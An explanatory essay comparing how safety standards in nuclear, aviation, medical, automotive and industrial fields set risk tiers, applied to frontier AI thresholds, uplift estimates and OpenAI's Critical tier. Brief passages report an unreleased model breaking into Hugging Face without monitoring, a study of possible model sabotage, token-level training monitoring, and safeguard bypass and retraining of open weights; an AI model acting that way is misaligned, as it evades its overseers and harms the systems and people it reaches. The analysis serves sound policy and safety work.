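They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to judge which general requirements to impose on power plants. Until risk estimates improve, they should inform these decisions but not determine them. For example, an estimate above the risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or regulator, or to run further tests,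 without automatically blocking the release.

Someone still has to choose the limit, and other industries don't agree on one. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million per year down to one in 100 billion. British limits for transporting dangerous substances treat one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. The corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are one in a billion and one in 100 billion. A frequency of one in ten million per year would therefore be acceptable under the British limits but a hundred times higher than the frequency the Swiss limits treat as unacceptable. Some of the gap may reflect the different activities, but a regulator borrowing a limit for AI could justify almost any number in this range.

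The effect of a risk limit also depends on which hazards and what period it covers. American regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic release and blast. They later adopted a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the overall risk about the same. An operator therefore gains nothing by dividing the hazard, at least among those three categories. For AI, Koessler and colleagues think a twelve-month period would fit the business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A one-year limit would not cover an attack begun with this year's model and completed in 2029.

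### Deriving a capability tier from a risk limit

To turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, Koessler and colleagues suggest building a model of the paths from a capability to harm and finding the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. In a simple version, A people a year make a serious attempt at a catastrophic attack, and each has a probability s₀ of succeeding without AI. With the model's full help the probability is u times as high, where u is the uplift. A fraction g of attackers get past the safeguards. The model then adds

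g × A × s₀ × (u − 1)

successful attacks per year. If a regulator allows it to add at most L, the largest permitted uplift is

u = 1 + L / (g × A × s₀).

Take L as one in 100,000 per year, the Class I boundary, and s₀ as one in a million. The permitted uplift depends on the other two quantities:

| Serious attempts per year | Permitted uplift without safeguards | Permitted uplift if safeguards stop nine attackers in ten |
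|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 201 |
| 5 | 3 | 21 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 3 |

The middle row produces three tiers. A model with an uplift below 3 needs no special safeguards, one between 3 and 21 needs safeguards that stop nine attackers in ten, and one above 21 needs something stronger. A developer could test models against these limits without re-estimating a frequency each time.

But the other rows show how much the tiers depend on the number of attempts, which nobody knows. If there are ten times as many, the first limit falls from 3 to 1.2. In the largest laboratory trial with novices, the 95% interval for uplift on a typical task ran from 0.74 to 2.62. For a single task, this shows that the 2025 models were below a limit of 3, but not that they were below 1.2. The calculation also assumes that AI does not increase the number of attempts and that all attackers are equally skilled.

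In the bottom row, attacks without any AI would already occur five times in 100,000 years, which is Class I. A limit on the total risk would then forbid every model, including harmless ones. This is why Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing danger. They think the limit should be an absolute amount, not a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They leave open whether the baseline should include current AI systems. They warn that if it includes the systems competitors are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

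Companies had not done this kind of calculation when Koessler and colleagues reviewed their policies in 2024. They seemed to consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, but not how likely it was to do so. This can make a threshold too strict, because harm may be unlikely if attackers lack access to the model or society has strengthened its defences.

### The incentive to estimate low

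A company that wants to release a model benefits from a low estimate of the model's risk, which Koessler and colleagues consider one of the main objections to risk thresholds. The more directly the decision depends on the estimate, the stronger the company's incentive to underestimate the risk. An uncertain, subjective method lets the company reach the answer it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility".

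How much a company is tempted to understate its risk depends on how large an error outsiders could detect. Suppose its honest estimate is three catastrophic attacks in 100,000 years, uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Reporting three in a million years would move the risk from Class I to Class II, and no reviewer could show that the figure was dishonest, because it falls within the range of uncertainty.

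Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use a larger and more varied group of outside assessors. A company could also divide an attack into stages and give each stage to a different assessor. For a biological weapon, one would estimate the effect of AI on forming the plan, another on acquiring the agent, and three others on producing, preparing and releasing it. No assessor would then know what answer would permit the model's release, which removes much of the opportunity to work backwards from the desired result. A bias shared by the assessors would remain, and multiplying their estimates would make it worse. If all five chose a probability half as high as they should, the combined estimate would be 32 times too low.

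Developers can manipulate capability tests too, by testing a model briefly, with poor tools, and reporting a low score. But an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test. The EU code requires providers to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as at least as safe as one already assessed. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than thirty business days. There is no comparable procedure for checking an estimate of how many people will attempt an attack.

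### OpenAI's Critical tier in use

OpenAI has provided the fullest public example of a company applying its highest tier. It first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The framework covers severe harm, which the 2025 version defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI considers likelihood when it decides which capabilities to track, because it requires a plausible path from the capability to severe harm. After that, the tiers depend on capabilities.

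OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

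In August 2026 OpenAI tested an upcoming model, Astra, and could not rule out that it had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. OpenAI paused work on the model. After several weeks of further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, the model could discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking.

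OpenAI therefore acted because it was unsure whether the model had the capability, without estimating the probability of an attack. Anthropic had followed the same rule in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The rule makes sense when underprotecting a dangerous model would be much worse than overprotecting a safe one. If it would be twenty times as bad, strict safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in 21, or about 5%. A developer can estimate a probability that large from test results and check its estimates over many models.

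OpenAI's Critical rating differs from Class I in the IEC matrix. IEC's classes describe the risk that remains after protection, and an operator may not ordinarily run a Class I risk. OpenAI's tiers describe what the model can do, which is closer to the unprotected risk, and a Critical rating leads to more safeguards rather than a ban. OpenAI's framework covers the remaining risk with the words "sufficiently minimize". IEC's procedure uses two frequencies to calculate how often safeguards may fail. OpenAI's framework has neither, so it relies on the judgement of the people who review the safeguards.

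*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now checks every token (a small unit of text that a model processes) while its most capable models train, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. An ALARP test would compare that cost with the value of the harm averted. Valuing the harm requires an estimate of how often it would occur, so OpenAI could not use such a test to decide whether 20% was too much or too little.

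Constantin also reports that the tiering failed in one case. The unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face in July had no such monitoring because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. Tying safeguards to capabilities works only if the developer recognises those capabilities in time. A tier based on frequency would not have helped, since the same underestimate would have lowered the estimated frequency.

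OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited its models. Its later publications give more weight to the stage a model has reached. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against large-scale misuse after release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage, so the decision takes into account how the model will be deployed, which a capability score alone does not. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI said it wants structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any frontier training run continues. It called the rigour of aviation and nuclear power an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

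### Words for likelihood, numbers for severity

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also built their original policies around capabilities. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy matched specific capabilities with safeguards, and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework defined "critical capability levels", at which a model might cause severe harm unless the company took precautions. Koessler and colleagues noted that Anthropic's policy already referred to an unacceptable level of risk and that at least one company planned to take likelihood into account.

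When developers include likelihood in their reports, they usually express it in words. In a 2025 report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developers, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". That risk came from misaligned behaviour by the model, not misuse, but the phrase shows why such judgements are hard to place in a matrix. Class IV is labelled "negligible", so a risk just above that would be Class III. But many people would also call a one-in-1,000 chance very low, and a catastrophe with that likelihood would be in Class I, so the phrase could fit any class except IV.

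Definitions of severity are much more precise than definitions of likelihood. California's SB 53, for example, sets limits of 50 casualties and a billion dollars in damage. A catastrophic risk under the law must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law gives no frequency at which a risk becomes material. The largest developers must publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and these thresholds may have several tiers. The law's structure therefore resembles that of the EU code, but with numerical limits for severity.

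The severity thresholds differ widely. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition but would fall below the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's 2025 definition, unless it also caused enormous economic damage. A developer could comply with both by using the lower threshold to decide what it must report and the higher one to decide which models need its strictest safeguards. To do this, it would need more than one "catastrophic" column in its risk matrix.

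### The case against capability tiers

Critics of capability tiers argue, with good reason, that capability is only part of the risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend relying on such tiers for now, but note that the tiers leave out the number of malicious users, their skill, their willingness to attack and how well society has prepared. Tiers based on the model alone will be too strict for a well-protected hosted service, too lenient for downloadable weights, or both.

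Developers can repair part of this by assigning a tier to each combination of model and deployment. GovAI's concern about trusted access illustrates why the combination matters. Giving a less restricted model to 500 vetted biologists could be safer than giving a restricted version to a hundred million unvetted users, but it could be more dangerous if one of the biologists sold access to an account. Developers can't distinguish these cases by a test score, but they can with rules on vetting, account security and monitoring, which don't require them to estimate how often attacks would occur.

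A second criticism concerns what the tests measure. Vanschoren's study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, proposes two triggers instead of one. A capability trigger would show whether a model could do something dangerous, and safety benchmarks would show how it behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests. This improves on a single trigger for models whose developers control access. It is less useful for downloadable weights, because anyone can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and a good result on the safety benchmark would create false confidence.

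Capability tiers can also shift over time. Under the EU code, a provider whose model reaches the highest tier must define another above it, and OpenAI released its first Critical model within two days of announcing the designation. Neither fact proves that the safeguards were inadequate. But tiers that can always be extended do not set a limit on acceptable danger, whereas a risk threshold at least commits a company to one in advance.

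The best defence of capability tiers is that they let each part of the decision go to someone who can check it. A developer can measure what a model does and how often testers get past its safeguards, and an independent evaluator can repeat both measurements. Governments can better judge how many groups want to carry out an attack and how capable those groups are. A regulator with access to government intelligence could choose the row of the uplift table and publish only the resulting capability limits, which developers could apply without seeing the secret evidence. Choosing the row would still be a judgement based on uncertain expert estimates, but the company that wanted to release the model would not make that choice.

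## How other safety and security standards do without frequency

A regulator who decides how many attacks to plan for is still estimating a frequency, even if the estimate stays secret. Engineers in other fields have often had to set tiers without a frequency estimate, because they could not tell how often software would fail or attackers would strike. Their standards base tiers on other factors, such as the worst outcome, the chance of averting it, or the effort an attack would take.

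### Design faults in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 uses failure rates only for random hardware failures, which come from wear and other degradation. SILMETRIC's *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014) explains that these failures happen at unpredictable times but at predictable rates. Systematic failures, which include all software failures, come from mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or operation. The 2010 edition of the standard, quoted in Ladkin's *Systematic and random error in systems* (2018), states that systematic failures "by their very nature, cannot be accurately predicted".

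The valve in Lundteigen's tank therefore has a calculated failure rate, but the controller's software does not. The software needs a "systematic capability" instead, a grade that shows which safety integrity level (SIL) it is suitable for. A developer earns a higher grade by using more of the techniques the standard lists. In an example from exida's *what is systematic vs. random capability*, fault detection in the software architecture is optional at SIL 1, recommended at SIL 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3.

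In *What do we know about software reliability?*, Ladkin (2020) accepts that software built with rigorous methods deserves more trust than code from an unsupervised contractor. But he calls the standard's version of this idea "check-boxy", because an assessor records whether the developer used a technique, not how or why.

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics can be used to study systematic failures, which some engineers deny. A program that fails on a given input will always fail on it, but if inputs arrive at random, so do the failures. This reasoning applies to pressure surges in a tank but not to attackers who search for a way past a model's safeguards. The bypasses they find still resemble systematic failures, since the developer can remove them only by changing the design.

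Required practices are therefore a sensible way to control the quality of AI safeguards, but they do not determine a deployment's tier. Under systematic capability, engineers do not have to estimate how often the software will fail, but they still have to estimate how often a plant will need the software in order to choose a safety integrity level (SIL).

### Severity alone in medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further in *Content of Premarket Submissions for Software Contained in Medical Devices* (2005), which it has since replaced. The FDA reasoned that traditional statistics could not give the probability of a software failure, so it advised manufacturers to rate the risk by severity, "assuming that the failure will occur". The level of concern was major if a flaw could lead to death or serious injury, moderate if it could lead to minor injury, and minor if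 injury was unlikely. Manufacturers chose the level before taking any safeguards into account. At the minor level they could leave out the design specification and the list of unresolved bugs, which the higher levels required.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical software, has similar classes. Class A software cannot cause injury, class B can cause minor injury, and class C can cause death or serious injury. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, the 2006 edition required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of a dangerous malfunction. Taken literally, this meant assuming that a program that could display the wrong drug would do so almost every time, and hardly any such product would have had an acceptable risk. A member of the standards committee explained that the assumption applied only to choosing the class. The 2015 amendment made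 that clear, but the Johner Institute reports that some auditors still apply the old wording.

The amendment also made likelihood part of the classification again. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) describes the revised classification as "risk-based". A manufacturer now considers controls outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on a pump's dose, and can use class A if the remaining risk is acceptable. To judge that risk, it has to consider how likely a software failure is to injure someone, which is often easier than estimating how likely the software is to fail.

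FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) also qualifies the severity rule. A manufacturer must supply "enhanced" documentation if a flaw could create a "probable" risk of death or serious injury, and according to a footnote, "probable" excludes "purely hypothetical risks". DASA, Australia's military aviation regulator, similarly sets software levels by the "worst credible" failure.

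A severity rule for AI would need a similar limit, because an imaginative analyst can connect almost any product to mass death. But a developer could then dismiss catastrophic misuse as hypothetical because it has never happened. Deciding which scenarios are credible is a judgement of likelihood, though a much coarser one than the IEC matrix requires, since nobody has to say whether the frequency is above or below one in 100,000 per year.

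Ignoring likelihood leads to over-control, with strict requirements imposed on products that pose little danger. A draft of the second edition of IEC 62304 would make this worse. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) explains that the draft merges classes B and C into a single level, so software that could cause only minor injury would face the same process as software that could kill. 8fold Governance, another consultancy, expects this to add many requirements for class B software. The Johner Institute reports that by July 2026 the committee had received almost 1,500 comments on the draft and publication might slip to 2029. German committee members were discussing a way for manufacturers to keep something like the old distinction within the merged level.

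### Severity in aviation software

Aviation has the longest experience with severity levels for software. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* summarises the current version, in which the worst effect of a failure determines how many objectives a developer must meet:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
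| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells applicants to satisfy every objective for their level. These objectives cover activities such as reviewing requirements and tracing each one to code and tests.

Aircraft systems as a whole do have numerical targets. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* where the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from. A fleet of a hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about ten million flight hours. If each aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and each of these occurs at a rate of one in a billion flight hours, the fleet can expect about one catastrophic failure in its lifetime.

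Rushby points out that the targets are failure rates but the software objectives are about correctness, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures. One answer, from work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, is that the evidence supports a claim that the software has no dangerous faults. If an assessor is justifiably 99.9% confident of this, the chance that the software ever fails dangerously is at most 0.1%, however long the fleet flies. This avoids the impossibly long tests needed to measure the failure rate directly. This argument is of little use for frontier AI, because nobody can be nearly certain that no request will defeat a model's safeguards.

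Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to an error in aircraft software, at least among airlines operating to North American and Western European standards. But he gives much of the credit to conditions outside the software rules, including thorough accident investigations, experienced companies and slow change, with ten or twenty years between generations of aircraft. AI developers replace their models far more often and have no catastrophic misuse to investigate.

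Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and exposed a weakness in rating by severity. Flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor gave false readings. The software met its specification, so more evidence of correctness would not have helped. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. Following an instruction from Congress, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it lowered a severity rating because it assumed that its staff would notice an attack in time.

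Some aviation rules don't depend on probability. One is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. For emergency lighting and evacuation slides, the FAA considers the probability of the relevant scenarios impossible to determine because so many things can lead to an evacuation, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An AI regulator could likewise require at least two independent barriers to prevent a model from helping with weapons. Inspectors could check that the barriers exist, but they would not know how much risk remained.

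### Exposure and controllability in cars

The automotive standard ISO 26262 treats random and systematic failures in the same way as IEC 61508, as Rajaram (2020) explains for the chipmaker Texas Instruments. But it chooses its safety levels without an unprotected accident frequency. Engineers assume that a function malfunctions and rate three things:

- Severity, from S1 for light injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones.
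- Exposure, from E1 to E4, for how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. E4 covers situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability, from C1 to C3, for how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. C3 means that fewer than nine in ten could usually do so.

The standard combines the ratings in a table that is equivalent to adding the three digits. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give ASIL C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Losing the brakes on all four wheels scores S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. Engineers typically assign headlights to ASIL B and tail lights to ASIL A.

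Exposure is a kind of likelihood, but engineers can measure it by observing ordinary driving. They cannot measure exposure to misuse this way, because attackers create the dangerous situation themselves. Even a fatal malfunction that drivers could not control gets only ASIL A if the situation is rare enough for E1. The ratings are also open to interpretation, and a one-step disagreement on any scale can change the level.

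Controllability transfers better to AI. If a developer sees a customer of a hosted service planning an attack, it can close the account and call the police. It usually has no such chance with someone who runs downloaded weights. The comparison with drivers is imperfect because a driver knows at once that the brakes have failed, while a developer may not notice a capable attacker who tries to look like a legitimate customer.

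### Attack feasibility and attacker resources

Carmakers also have to protect vehicles against hackers, and past accident rates are little guide to future attacks. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, rates an attack's feasibility as high, medium, low or very low, instead of estimating its likelihood. One method in its annexes gives points for the time an attack needs, the attacker's expertise, the necessary knowledge of the system, the window of opportunity and the equipment. Harder attacks get more points, so a total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. An example matrix then combines feasibility with impact to give a risk value from 1 to 5.

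The rationale is that experts can judge what an attack requires even if they don't know how many people will attempt it. But feasibility can be a poor substitute for likelihood when an attack is hard to invent but easy to repeat. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a moving Jeep over a mobile network after about a year of work, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Their attack would score 19 points for taking more than six months and 6 for requiring an expert, which is enough for a "very low" feasibility rating. Someone who obtained the finished tools could have repeated it in far less time. Bypasses for language models spread in the same way, since one expert can publish a method that thousands of novices copy.

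The scoring also treats different kinds of obstacles as interchangeable. A long development time can offset easy access, although a patient attacker may hardly care about the time. The points are ratings on separate scales, so adding them is open to Krisper's objection to arithmetic on ranks.

IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, starts from the attacker instead:

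| Security level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

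The owner of a plant divides it into zones and sets a target level for each, so a safety controller can have stronger protection than an office printer. The series' procedure for detailed risk assessment still includes an estimate of likelihood, but the levels themselves describe an opponent, which gives engineers a definite threat to design defences against.

However, nobody has to show that a zone would stop such an opponent. One part of the series lists the controls that each level requires, and an assessor checks that they are present. Ladkin's complaint about ticking boxes applies here too. Terms such as "moderate resources" also need interpretation, and AI could change their meaning by giving an attacker with general skills the abilities of a specialist. A defence built for SL 2 might then face attacks that the standard associates with SL 3.

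### The design basis threat

Nuclear security regulators describe the opponent more concretely, in a "design basis threat" that sets out the attackers a facility's security must be able to defeat. The American version includes vehicle bombs, cyberattacks, and well-trained, armed attackers who are prepared to die and may have help from an insider. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes an outline and keeps the details secret. It assumes that such a group will attack, without estimating how often, and tests power plants with mock attacks at least once every three years.

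The main advantage of this approach over a list of controls is its mock attacks. In the 1990s, they exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the American plants tested. Inspectors who only counted fences and guards could have missed many of these weaknesses.

Choosing the adversary is the difficult part. The NRC strengthened its design basis threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but congressional auditors criticised the process in 2006 because NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft after hearing from the industry. This made it look as though the industry's view of what it could reasonably defend against had influenced the threat. The rules also exempt plants from defending themselves against enemy states, and the NRC decided in 2007 not to add a deliberate crash by a large aircraft. It left active defence against such attacks to the government and later required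 designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a crash. A plant can therefore meet the NRC's requirements even though the design basis threat omits a known danger.

A regulator could write a similar description for frontier AI, such as five people with graduate training in biology, £200,000 and six months. Testers with those resources would try to obtain prohibited help, and the developer could release the model only if they failed. AI companies' capability thresholds already include a simple version of this when they refer to what a novice could do with a model. But the description would need regular revision, because new tools would let the same five people do more. A pass would also not show whether a stronger group would fail, or how many groups of either strength exist.

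### One model, two deployments

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model that can help with a biological weapon and can either offer it as a monitored service or publish the weights. There are between 0.5 and 50 serious attempts a year, and the model's full help adds between one in a million and one in 100,000 to the chance that an attempt succeeds. Every attacker gets the full help if the weights are published, while between 1% and 10% of attackers get past the safeguards on the service.

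The weights would then add between five successful attacks in ten million years and five in 10,000 years. The service would add between five in a billion years and five in 100,000 years. The three approaches class the deployments as follows:

| Approach | Monitored service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| IEC matrix, whole range | Any class from I to IV | Class I, II or III |
| IEC matrix, top of the range | Class I | Class I |
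| Severity alone | Highest level | Highest level |
| Severity and feasibility of bypassing the safeguards | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Severity and feasibility of the whole attack | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

The IEC matrix does not clearly separate the two deployments. Their ranges overlap across three classes, and a cautious regulator who used the top of each range would put both in Class I. Yet if the same attackers would try either one, publishing the weights is 10 to 100 times as dangerous, however many attempts they make and however much the model helps them. The matrix loses this ratio because it classes each deployment separately.

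Severity alone cannot separate them either, since a successful attack would be equally deadly. Under the current IEC 62304, account checks and monitoring outside the model could count as external controls and lower the class of the service. But someone would first have to judge the remaining risk acceptable, which raises the problem of frequency again.

Over-control could be expensive. Suppose the strictest safeguards cost £10 million a year for each model, and 50 models have some credible connection to mass death but only five give attackers material help. A severity rule would apply the safeguards to all 50 at a cost of £500 million a year, of which £450 million would go on the other 45 models. The total may be reasonable if nobody can tell which five are dangerous, but most of it is wasted if capability tests can identify them.

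Attack feasibility does separate the deployments when the assessor scores only the step of getting the model's unrestricted help. These scores use the points in the annex to ISO/SAE 21434:

| Factor | Monitored service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
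| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 (medium) | 8 (high) |

The result depends heavily on expert opinion. If another assessor thought that bypassing the service's safeguards would take two months, the time score would rise from 4 to 17 and the total to 30. Feasibility would then drop to "very low", and the risk value would fall from 4 to 2. If somebody posted a working bypass online, the service would score about as badly as the weights until the developer fixed it.

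The assessor also has to choose the right step to score. Building and using a biological weapon would probably take more than six months and several kinds of expert, which already gives 27 points. The laboratory step is equally hard in both cases, so feasibility is "very low" for both deployments. The rating then does not reflect the difference in safeguards, even though getting past them is the only step the developer controls.

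Even a well-judged feasibility rating does not measure total risk, because it is the same whether one person a year attempts the attack or a thousand do. A regulator also cannot add up the ratings of fifty deployments or compare them with the cost of a safeguard. A test against a fixed adversary depends less on opinion but has the same limitation. The five-person team might spend six months attacking the service and fail, but remove the safeguards within days if it had the weights. The regulator would then have a clear reason to treat the two deployments differently, but would still not know whether the service was safe enough to allow.
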